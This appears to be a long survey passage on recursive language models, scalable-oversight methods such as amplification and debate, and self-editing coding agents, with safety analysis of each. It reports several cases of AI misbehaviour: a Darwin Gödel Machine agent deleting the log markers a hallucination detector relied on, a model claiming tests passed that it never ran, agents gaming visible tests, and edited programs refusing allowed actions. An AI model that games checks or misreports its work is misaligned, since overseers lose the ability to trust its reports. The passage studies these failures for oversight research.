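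At depth 1, the average cost per question ranged from $0.11 to $0.99. The median run cost less than giving GPT-5 the text directly, but a few long runs raised the average above it.

An RLM can also help when the input is short but the reasoning is long. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and an RLM using it solved 50.6%. The effect varied widely by subject, with the share of problems solved rising from 36.6% to 93% in chess but falling from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics. With written instructions on how to split the problems, the RLM solved 65.6% and beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject, so some of the gain came from people's advice.

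The results were less consistent with Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model. On the counting task, its score fell from 48 at depth 1 to 26 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such drops to programming mistakes, which the model also makes inside calls that have their own Python sessions. It also made hundreds or thousands of calls where GPT-5 made about ten. In one run on the pairs task, it had apparently built the correct list by the end of its first step. It then redid the work five times and returned a wrong answer that it had written without using the stored list.

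### Follow-up work in 2026

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), an independent reproduction using DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, found that deeper recursion usually made performance worse. When DeepSeek had to find one phrase hidden in a long text, it was right every time on its own, 85% of the time at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2. The average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the system was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text but returned the ones from nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126).

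Wang also reports that recursion raised DeepSeek's score on the counting task from 0% to 42%, but this gain is misleading. According to his debugging notes, the model in one run that scored zero had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. Kimi K2, which scored 86.6% on its own, dropped to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. Each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, so only the largest differences mean much.

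Other groups have had worse results. *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about rules, found that an RLM setup cut GPT-5.1's accuracy on the Airline test from 86% to 12.5%, but made little difference on a simpler test with a fixed set of answers. *π²* (2026) reports that more than half of its RLM results were incomplete because the published software overflowed the context window. Prompting an existing model to work recursively is evidently unreliable, so several groups have trained models to do it.

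Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, use reinforcement learning on the whole tree of calls. Each call earns a reward for its own result, plus a bonus that depends on the calls it made:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its direct sub-calls that succeeded).

With λ = 0.4, a successful call earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 if one of its two sub-calls succeeds. Because the bonus depends on the share of sub-calls that succeed rather than the number, the model cannot earn a larger bonus just by making more calls. In a crafting game where items require other items, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on medium-difficulty tasks solved much harder ones, with calls up to ten levels deep. The limit that Wang and others encountered therefore seems to come at least partly from training.

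A program can check whether an item was crafted, but usually not whether a sub-task the model invented was done well. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the parent call writes a weighted list of success criteria before the child starts. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the child scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three criteria, its reward is 0.65. Lyu and colleagues train the parent to write criteria that rank attempts in the same order as an outside check does, because rewarding it for the final result could teach the model to write easy criteria and then satisfy them. The method improved on earlier recursive training by 5.4 and 13.1 points on two benchmarks.

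In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that recursion lets a model handle unfamiliar tasks because each call can still receive a familiar kind of input. In their tests, recursive language models (RLMs) trained on short texts could do the same task on texts 2 to 64 times longer. They also trained RLM-27B, based on Qwen3.8-27B, on example runs from artificial tasks. It averaged 58.5 on eight difficult benchmarks, compared with 46.1 for the untrained model in the same scaffold. The trained model called another model in 97% of its runs, compared with 43% for the untrained one.

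However, another AI model designed the artificial tasks to teach strategies suited to those eight benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not entirely unfamiliar. Training the same model on the general collection of short tasks raised its average by only 2.4 points.

### What an overseer can read

A run produces a tree of calls, each with a readable input and output. Safety analysis needs bounded units and readable communication between them, and the calls meet both requirements unusually well. In the formal version of the design in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a call returns only its answer to its parent. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the calls as a stack in which the running model reads only the top item. An auditor therefore knows what text each call read and can rerun the call with one sentence of that text changed.

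Recursion of this kind also adds little or no opaque serial depth, as long as everything that passes between calls is readable. Lyu and colleagues' criteria also give an overseer a record of what the parent call required, written before it received the result. But the model uses the same parameters to write the criteria, do the work and grade it, so a blind spot could affect all three.

The tree does not show the reasoning inside a call. When a call receives an article and returns a name, the name may have come from the article or from the model's memory, as DeepSeek's magic numbers apparently did. An overseer can check the name against the article, but a judgement is harder to check. The final answer also may not come from the tree. Qwen3-Coder discarded the list its calls had built, so someone who had checked every one of those calls would have approved work that the final answer did not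 use.

Other errors arise only when the parent combines the results. Suppose one call reports that a contract requires payment within 30 days, and another reports that "days" means working days. If the parent's code keeps only the first reply, the final answer is wrong even though both calls were right. A harmful task can likewise consist of steps that each look harmless, so a monitor that checks one call at a time could approve them all. The monitor also has to read the root's code, which contains the plan.

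The number of messages is also a problem. In Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's tests, an older and weaker Qwen model averaged about 700 sub-calls per run. Training may also make the messages harder to read, because Gandhi and colleagues reward calls for succeeding, whether or not people can understand the parent's requests.

There is some evidence that splitting a task makes a model's written reasoning more faithful to how it reached its answer. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* compares ordinary chain of thought with methods that break a question into sub-questions. One of these methods answers each sub-question separately, so the model cannot adjust a step to fit a conclusion it has already reached. The methods that split questions produced more faithful reasoning, but the most faithful method was not the most accurate. The study used older models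 and did not test deep trees of sub-questions.

### Splitting a judgement until people can check it

In *Factored Cognition*, the research organisation Ought uses the term for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought was interested in supervising the process as well as the result. If people can check each step, they may not need to be able to judge the final answer.

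Early experiments gave modest support for splitting up tasks. In late 2018, programmers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing the code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* describes arithmetic tasks that GPT-3 could do only when they were split up. Arithmetic has known rules for splitting a problem, which most judgements lack.

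Iterated amplification turns factored cognition into a training method. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a person answering a question with access to the model M. The developer trains the model to imitate the person-plus-model team, then gives the person the improved model and repeats:

Mₙ₊₁ is trained to imitate Amp(Mₙ).

Suppose the first model can answer questions that take a person five minutes. A person can then split a larger question into ten such parts, have the model answer each one, and combine the results to answer a question that would take most of an hour alone. The next model learns to give that answer directly, so the person can split a still larger question into ten hour-long parts. After n rounds, the model imitates a tree of people n levels deep, although nobody ever builds the whole tree.

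*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that a model could learn complex behaviour this way without an external reward. The tests used algorithmic problems, so they are weak evidence about whether people can split up an ethical or strategic judgement. The method is also less transparent than an RLM, because once a model has learned to answer directly, there is no longer a tree behind the answer for an auditor to inspect. One version therefore has Amp(M) periodically examine the model M during training.

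Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes that people first train an agent A₁ using their own feedback. At each later step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps them evaluate the work of agent Aₖ. If Aₖ designs a bridge, for example, earlier agents might check the load calculations and summarise the risks, so that an engineer can compare two designs. The method assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, and that each helper's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to judge. The first assumption is doubtful for work whose consequences appear only years later.

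Lyu and colleagues' system resembles recursive reward modelling with most of the human judgement removed, because the model writes its own criteria and grades its own sub-calls. The criteria are trained using an outside check, but that check may be another language model.

### How errors grow with depth

All these methods depend on small errors staying small. Errors compound as they do in a chain of parts, but each level of splitting multiplies the number of parts. If every question splits into ten, three levels give a thousand pieces, and even pieces that are right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, are all right only 37% of the time. If b is the number of pieces per question and c the chance that someone splits or combines them wrongly, then at worst

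error with d + 1 levels = c + b × (error with d levels).

Asking each question more than once can reverse this growth. If three people answer each question independently and the majority wins, an error rate of e becomes about 3e². The chance of at least one error in ten such questions is then about 30e², which is less than e whenever e is below 1 in 30. In that case, ignoring mistakes in how questions are split, each extra level makes the answer more reliable. The calculation fails if the three answers share an error, as answers from copies of one model often do.

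Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab made a similar measurement using 87 tasks that RLM-27B could solve 97.5% of the time. They joined the tasks into chains of four, where solving one task revealed the next. If its errors were independent, the model would have fully solved about 90% of the chains, even without the second attempt it had at each task. It solved only 55%. The model worked through all four tasks in one growing context, and the earlier tasks apparently interfered with the later ones.

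After further training, RLM-27B handed the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself each time it finished one, and solved 77.5% of the chains. So extra depth can reduce errors when it gives each call a cleaner start. Merely prompting the model to work this way lowered the figure to 47%. The expected 90% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers had chosen tasks RLM-27B had already solved.

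### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is a way to use a deep tree without checking all of it. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. One breaks its claim into subclaims, the other picks a subclaim it considers false, and they repeat this with that subclaim until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over three rounds, the judge checks one piece out of a thousand. Debate works only if an honest opponent can find the false piece.

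*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in an argument by splitting an easy question into subclaims that are too hard for anyone to settle. The paper traces these obfuscated arguments to work by Barnes in 2020. The conclusion is false, so at least one subclaim must be false, but no one can find it by checking single steps.

Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. A fast test can show that it is not prime, but there is no known practical way to find its factors. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into a thousand ranges and asserts that each range contains none. The opponent knows that exactly one of these assertions is false but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing which.

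In this case the judge could run the fast test, but harder questions may not have one. If an opponent claims that an argument has a flaw but doesn't say where, the judge can't reject the argument on that basis alone, because a dishonest opponent could make the same claim about any long, correct argument.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still proposes the subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, only gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. In the example, the estimator can give each of the thousand assertions a probability of 99.9%, which is consistent with one of them being false. The prover would have to show that a particular estimate is clearly wrong, and it can't, so the estimator no longer loses for being unable to find the flaw.

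*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the guarantee that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to those of a dishonest one. An argument is stable, roughly, if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims do not change the conclusion much. The argument about ranges is not stable. If the number really were prime, an honest prover using the same thousand ranges would need the estimator to raise each probability from 99.9% to 100%. Each correction is too small to win a dispute over, but together they determine whether the estimator concludes that the number is prime. The honest prover would need a different argument, and there is no guarantee that every true claim has a stable one.

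The guarantee also applies only to debaters that play well. Relying on it means assuming that training produces such debaters and that the judge can settle the small disputes at the end. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* adds that even when the debaters are honest and the judge reaches the right verdict, the transcript may still disclose information that it should not.

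## Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents edit their own tools, prompts or control code and keep the changes, so each version can write the next. A recursive language model, by contrast, has the same scaffold after a task as before it. Self-editing agents need a way to decide which edits to keep. The strictest design requires a mathematical proof that an edit is an improvement, while current systems rely on test scores.

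### Proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it finds a proof that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed self-referential mathematical formulas in 1931. The Alignment Forum's *Gödel machine* explains that one part of the program, the solver, works on the task while another, the searcher, looks for proofs. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's entire initial code and a utility function, which scores outcomes by expected reward and computation time.

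The machine switches to new code when it can prove that

expected utility (switch now) > expected utility (keep the old code and go on searching).

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better rewrite later, which is why Schmidhuber (2005) could call the rewrites globally optimal rather than just better than the present code. But the guarantee depends on the axioms. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, the machine may correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

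Some rewrites are easy to justify this way. If the machine finds a sorting routine that always gives the same output in fewer steps, it can prove both facts from the code. An agent built on a language model would have to prove how a network with billions of parameters will behave on tasks that nobody has fully described. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They give the example of adding a tool that runs tests, which seems bound to help a coding agent but may confuse it in a setup the tool wasn't designed for.

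### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that more computing power would not remove. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. The agent cannot check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen. It therefore needs a general principle, for every action b:

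if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this already. But the logician Martin Löb proved that, for any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can also prove P. So if T could prove the principle for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. A trustworthy T therefore cannot prove the principle in general, and the agent cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

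The agent could approve a successor that uses a system weaker than T, because T may be able to prove the weaker system reliable. But that successor could then approve only a still weaker one, so each generation would lose some reasoning ability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered the underlying problem only partly solved.

The obstacle does not prevent a machine from proving that one particular change is safe, as with the sorting routine. It also does not affect a system that accepts test results in place of proofs. Such a system loses the guarantee that a proof provides, and how far its changes can be trusted depends on the quality of its tests.

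### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced proof with testing and added an archive of earlier versions, inspired by biological evolution. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, built around a language model whose parameters never change. The agent can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working children.
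2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

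The choice of parent follows a formula. If agent i solves a share αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ working children, its weight is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ),

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds an agent that scores 50% and has four children, one that scores 40% and has none, and one that scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.100, 0.269 and 0.047, so their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The best agent has already had several tries, and the search mostly moves on to the second best. The weakest keeps a real chance, in case a poor version leads to a good one later.

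In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored worse than their own parents.

### What the search found

The experiments used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real faults reported in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score a little more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

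The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The agent learned to view part of a file by line number and to replace specific text instead of overwriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to pick the best. The starting agent was deliberately basic, so a large part of the gain came from adding features that human-designed agents often have. The best agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but worse than the leading closed systems.

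Some of the measured gain also comes from luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to select an agent that did unusually well on those tasks. The SWE-bench figure may have the same problem, since it comes from at most 200 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

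Zhang, Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see what each contributed. The table gives the best scores on the tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

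In the second row, which is the most relevant to recursion, an editor that never improved still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, so self-improvement in the strict sense accounts for about 11 of the 30 points gained. There is also some direct evidence that the agents became better at editing themselves. About 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit.

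Both comparisons somewhat favour the full system, because its runs cost more. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost $22,000, while runs with a fixed editor or without the archive cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report only one figure for each alternative.

They then tried the finished agents with other models and on the other benchmark.

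| Agent developed on | Test | Starting agent | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

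The edits developed on SWE-bench transferred well, and on Polyglot they did nearly as well as edits developed there. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about one point when switched to either Claude model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues present all the model transfers as evidence that the improvements are general, but the Polyglot agent's small gains hardly support this.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most. It did slightly worse than its predecessor in the starting scaffold and much better in the evolved one. Testing a model in one scaffold can therefore miss most of what it can do, which affects when developers should repeat their safety tests.

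Epoch AI has since rated the SWE-bench Verified benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws affect the 50% figure more than the comparison with the starting agent, because both agents used the same model and tests. But a search that keeps whatever passes can also adapt agents to the faults in the tests. The good result on Polyglot is some evidence that such adaptation was not the main source of the gain.

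### What each system can change

Self-editing systems differ in which parts they may edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the agent's tools, prompts and workflow, but cannot edit the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. It still counts as recursive self-improvement because the edited agent makes the next edit.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Maxime Robeyns and colleagues introduced at about the same time, also edits its own code but always builds on the best version so far. The third row of the first results table reports results for an imitation of this approach. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole "clade", a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It can therefore rank an agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants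 above a high scorer whose descendants fail. Live-SWE-Agent edits its tools while working on a task.

Two other designs, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the procedure that produces the modifications editable too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). This comes closer to Schmidhuber's idea of a machine that can rewrite any part of itself, but without his requirement of proof.

Some of the newest systems edit less. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a new field, such as the files of a law firm, by writing its own instructions, skills and memories. It first summarises the documents and sets itself practice tasks. Then it attempts training tasks in parallel, works out why it failed and edits the instructions and skills. It keeps only edits that fix failures without breaking a sample of tasks that already worked. It also stores notes on how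 the learning went and uses them to guide later edits.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested Recursa on a legal benchmark and measured the share of held-out tasks on which an answer passed every check. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Recursa raised this share by 25 percentage points, to 55.0%. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the gain was 11 points, to 46.0%. The same model did the tasks and the learning, so the gains did not come from a stronger teacher.

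*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Recuris. On customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, Recuris raised the success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 58.3% to 76.1% and that of Claude Opus 5 from 72.4% to 87.9%. These gains are for the whole system over each model in its ordinary scaffold, so they include the effect of a memory structure that people designed.

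| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts and workflow | Model, tests, archive and choice of parent |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its own code | Model, and the rule of building on the best version |
| Recuris | Skills, the record of progress, the rules for retrieving skills, and the checks for completed goals | Model, tools, the agent that proposes edits, and the final test for accepting them |
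| Recursa | Instructions, skills and memory | Model and control code |

A system can be unsafe even if it can edit only a few of its parts. Recuris can revise the checks that decide whether it has completed a goal, such as refunding an order, so a bad edit could make it record unfinished work as done. Its fixed final test limits this risk, because an edited memory must repair the failed tasks without making results worse on a separate set. In Recursa, a skill is mostly text but can include scripts, so editing a skill can mean editing code as well as notes.

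### Removing the markers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model's input grew very long, it sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed, though it had never run them.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented calls. If it invented none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

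After 150 rounds, one agent had reached a score of 1.67 by genuine means, such as deleting invented results from the text. Another had a perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

The researchers hid the detection code from the agents during self-editing, and saw more gaming when it was visible. Hiding it evidently helped, but the agents could still edit the log the detector relied on. The model described the change in the rewritten code as a move to a "structured format", and it looks like a routine clean-up. The edit alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to deceive the detector, and the search would have rewarded the edit either way.

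In the main experiments, o1 saw the hidden benchmark tests while it was suggesting improvements, so it could have written solutions directly into the agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues read the logs and edits and found no sign that it had. However, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that helped develop the system, reports seeing failures such as edits that pass benchmarks and then fail in deployment, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints.

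### How far test scores can mislead

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the gap between passing tests and building what the developer asked for. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which covered each required feature separately. A hidden set used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, while a hidden test would run a query that needs both. The gap is

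Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but its pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, whichever of three search methods they used. The most blatant case was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

The gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, where one run in ten has a larger gap, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all of them had some gap. Giving the agents more rounds of search did not reliably close the gap.

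Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which seems too broad. A program whose features work separately but not together may just be a failed attempt at a hard task. The distinction makes little difference in an automatic search, though, because an evaluator that uses only the visible tests will keep a program that fails this way as readily as one that games the tests.

These agents wrote ordinary software, not their own code. A self-editing agent could do worse, because each accepted edit becomes part of the system that makes the next one. With OpenAI's Codex, the largest gap came when the search always kept the candidate with the best visible score. Other agents did not show this pattern, so it is a warning about such rules, not a general result.

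Tests can also reject correct solutions. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) tested the scoring program they had written for a version of SWE-bench on 50 solutions known to be correct, and it rejected 23. They found its faults only because they ran this check. In a self-editing loop, such a program would have discarded good edits and perhaps favoured strange ones that happened to pass.

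### How an improvement becomes unsafe

An agent can also become unsafe without gaming anything, which researchers sometimes call misevolution. Earlier studies of evolving agents have reported insecure reuse of tools, degraded memory and drifting behaviour. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after such a failure appears, particularly why a system might keep running a program that has failed its tests.

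The main example is a program that checks a user's permission before every protected action. Language models repeatedly edited such programs to make them use fewer resources. One natural edit is to store the answer and check again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every initial test. Later, the service starts to let one user pass permission on to another. If the first user then loses access, the second user's token keeps its old version number, so the edited program continues to act on the stored permission. The original program remains correct because it checks every time.

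The researchers ran 72 such editing histories, 24 with each of three models, and introduced the new kind of permission after four generations. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 became unsafe. Those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse allowed actions. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs.

Another 48 histories combined OpenEvolve's search software with the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents, updating the archive and scoring. When the system chose a program by its stored scores, 22 histories ended with an unsafe program, even after 100 rounds. The archive held a correct alternative every time, but the system still used scores from before the change.

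Updating the scores solved most of the problem. In a matched comparison of 60 rounds, none of the 48 selected programs was unsafe on the original tests, but 3 were unsafe on new combinations of events. The choice of which programs to retest also mattered. In the 72 histories, 22 unsafe programs were still running at the end when the system retested only the parents. When it retested the program that was about to run, none of the programs running at the end was unsafe on the original tests, although the system still sometimes used unsafe parents.

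A second reason unsafe programs persist is a rule that keeps the current program whenever the system rejects every proposed replacement. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposals failed. The rule kept the unsafe program in use in all 14, while returning to the original program restored safety each time. This result follows almost directly from how the two rules work, but it shows that the designer has to decide what should run when every option fails, in addition to making the system reject bad edits.

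Two of the safer methods ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. One method was full retesting, and the other was returning to an earlier program that passes the current tests.

These numbers don't measure how often such failures occur in real systems, because the researchers chose a change that would break a tempting shortcut, and the programs were small. The models that edited the code also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment covers the inheritance of unsafe code but not the effects of an editor that changes itself.

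*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* offers a wider classification of such problems, based on existing studies. It distinguishes six ways in which risk can show itself over successive updates:

- An agent's priorities drift from what people intended.
- Later updates build on earlier mistakes.
- False or malicious information enters the agent's stored experience.
- A safety property that used to hold becomes weaker.
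- The evaluator changes, or a fixed but faulty evaluator selects the wrong updates.
- Unsafe tendencies pass to successors or to other systems.

The stored permission is an example of a weakened safety property, and the removed markers are an example of faulty selection. The categories overlap, as the survey notes, since the stored permission also survived because of outdated scores. The survey's more useful suggestion is to examine four things separately: the system at one moment, each accepted update, the whole sequence of updates, and everything that descends from them. For example, a coding agent might save a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. Deleting that skill would not remove it from a second agent that had already copied it.

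### Auditing the scaffold

If an agent can change this much while its model stays the same, tests that developers schedule around the model may miss something. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make this argument, starting from a simple piece of mathematics. Suppose a score V measures the quality of an agent's work and cannot exceed 1. If the agent starts at V₀ and gains ηₜ in round t, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀.

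An agent that starts at 0.4 and cannot exceed 1 can gain at most 0.6 in total. It could gain 0.05 a round for at most twelve rounds, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. The same holds for any lower ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that self-revision levels off as long as the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed, and can avoid this only if that set keeps growing.

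They then assume that each frozen model has a ceiling on what it can do, whatever scaffold surrounds it. Rewriting the scaffold cannot raise this ceiling, but it may let the agent do things it could not do before. For example, an agent might write and keep a script that runs each test in isolation, then use it to check repairs it previously could not verify. On this view, an agent with a frozen model will eventually stop improving, but its abilities may change before then.

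The mathematics is correct but is of little use for judging danger. Any score with a maximum levels off, and if the test is too easy, it can do so while the agent's ability is still growing. The argument assumes that each model has a ceiling and doesn't help estimate how high it is. A ceiling far above the abilities the developer has tested would offer little protection.

The claim that new scaffolds let an agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't is also still a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to test it, which nobody has yet run. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn. The first provides no tools, the second lets the agent run tests, the third adds code search, and the fourth lets it write new tools and keep them. At each level, researchers would count how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If the count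 rises from level to level, the scaffolds have made new tasks solvable, but if it stays flat, they have only made the agent quicker at tasks it could already do.

Their data do not settle the question. On 55 software faults, Claude Sonnet gained an average of 0.156 in one round of revision, then 0.068, then 0.029. But the program stopped working on each task once it passed, so the remaining tasks were fewer and harder each time. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, the amount of code changed also tended to fall from one saved version to the next, as it had in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. The decline may simply reflect how people and machines finish a piece of work.

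The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some support for the hypothesis, since its score rose by 30 points with a frozen model. But that score counts success in a single run, and the improved agent makes several attempts within each run, so part of the gain could come from searching more among solutions the model could already produce. The proposed experiment would distinguish this from an increase in the range of solutions the agent can find.

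If an agent becomes able to carry out a dangerous task reliably, an auditor may not need to know whether the old version would have managed it once in a hundred attempts. The practical case for monitoring scaffolds is therefore stronger than the theoretical one.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which set out when each company will test for dangerous abilities. They accept that the companies already test their models with good scaffolds, but object that new assessments mostly follow events in training, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing power. If someone, or the agent itself, rewrites the scaffold between assessments, nothing triggers a new one.

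How much this omission matters depends on how good the tested scaffold was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rise from 19.0% to 59.5% is an extreme case, because the starting scaffold was so basic. Recuris is more informative, because it added more than 15 points to the success rate of Claude Opus 5, a much newer model. That gain was in customer service, which is not a dangerous ability, and the comparison also started from an ordinary scaffold rather than the best one available. Still, it suggests that a model could improve substantially after a company finishes testing it, without any further training.

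Requiring a full assessment after every edit would be unworkable for an agent that edits itself many times a day. A developer could instead run a short set of tests after each edit, and a full assessment only when the results rise by some agreed amount or the agent gains a new kind of tool. The short tests would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as ordinary performance, and the agent must not be able to edit them.

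### Reading, comparing and reversing edits

An edit to code is easier to inspect than a change to a model's parameters. A reviewer can display which lines changed, run the old and new versions on the same input, and restore the old one. The Darwin Gödel Machine records the ancestry of every agent in its archive. The researchers could print a few dozen lines of code to show how one agent had obtained its perfect score. They could not have done this if training had taught the model to avoid the detector, because the change would have been in its parameters.

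Readable records can also help find the source of a failure. Yu and colleagues compared two ways of identifying which part of Recuris's memory had caused a task to fail. Diagnoses based on a structured record of each step were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% for those based on the final outcome alone.

But a reviewer can understand an edit and still not foresee its effect. The program that stored permissions contained no suspicious line, and a reviewer would probably have approved it as a sensible optimisation. It became dangerous only when another part of the service changed, and to anticipate that, the reviewer would have had to notice an assumption that nobody had written down. The language model at the centre of the agent adds further uncertainty, because a small change to a prompt can alter the model's behaviour in ways that no one can predict by reading the prompt.

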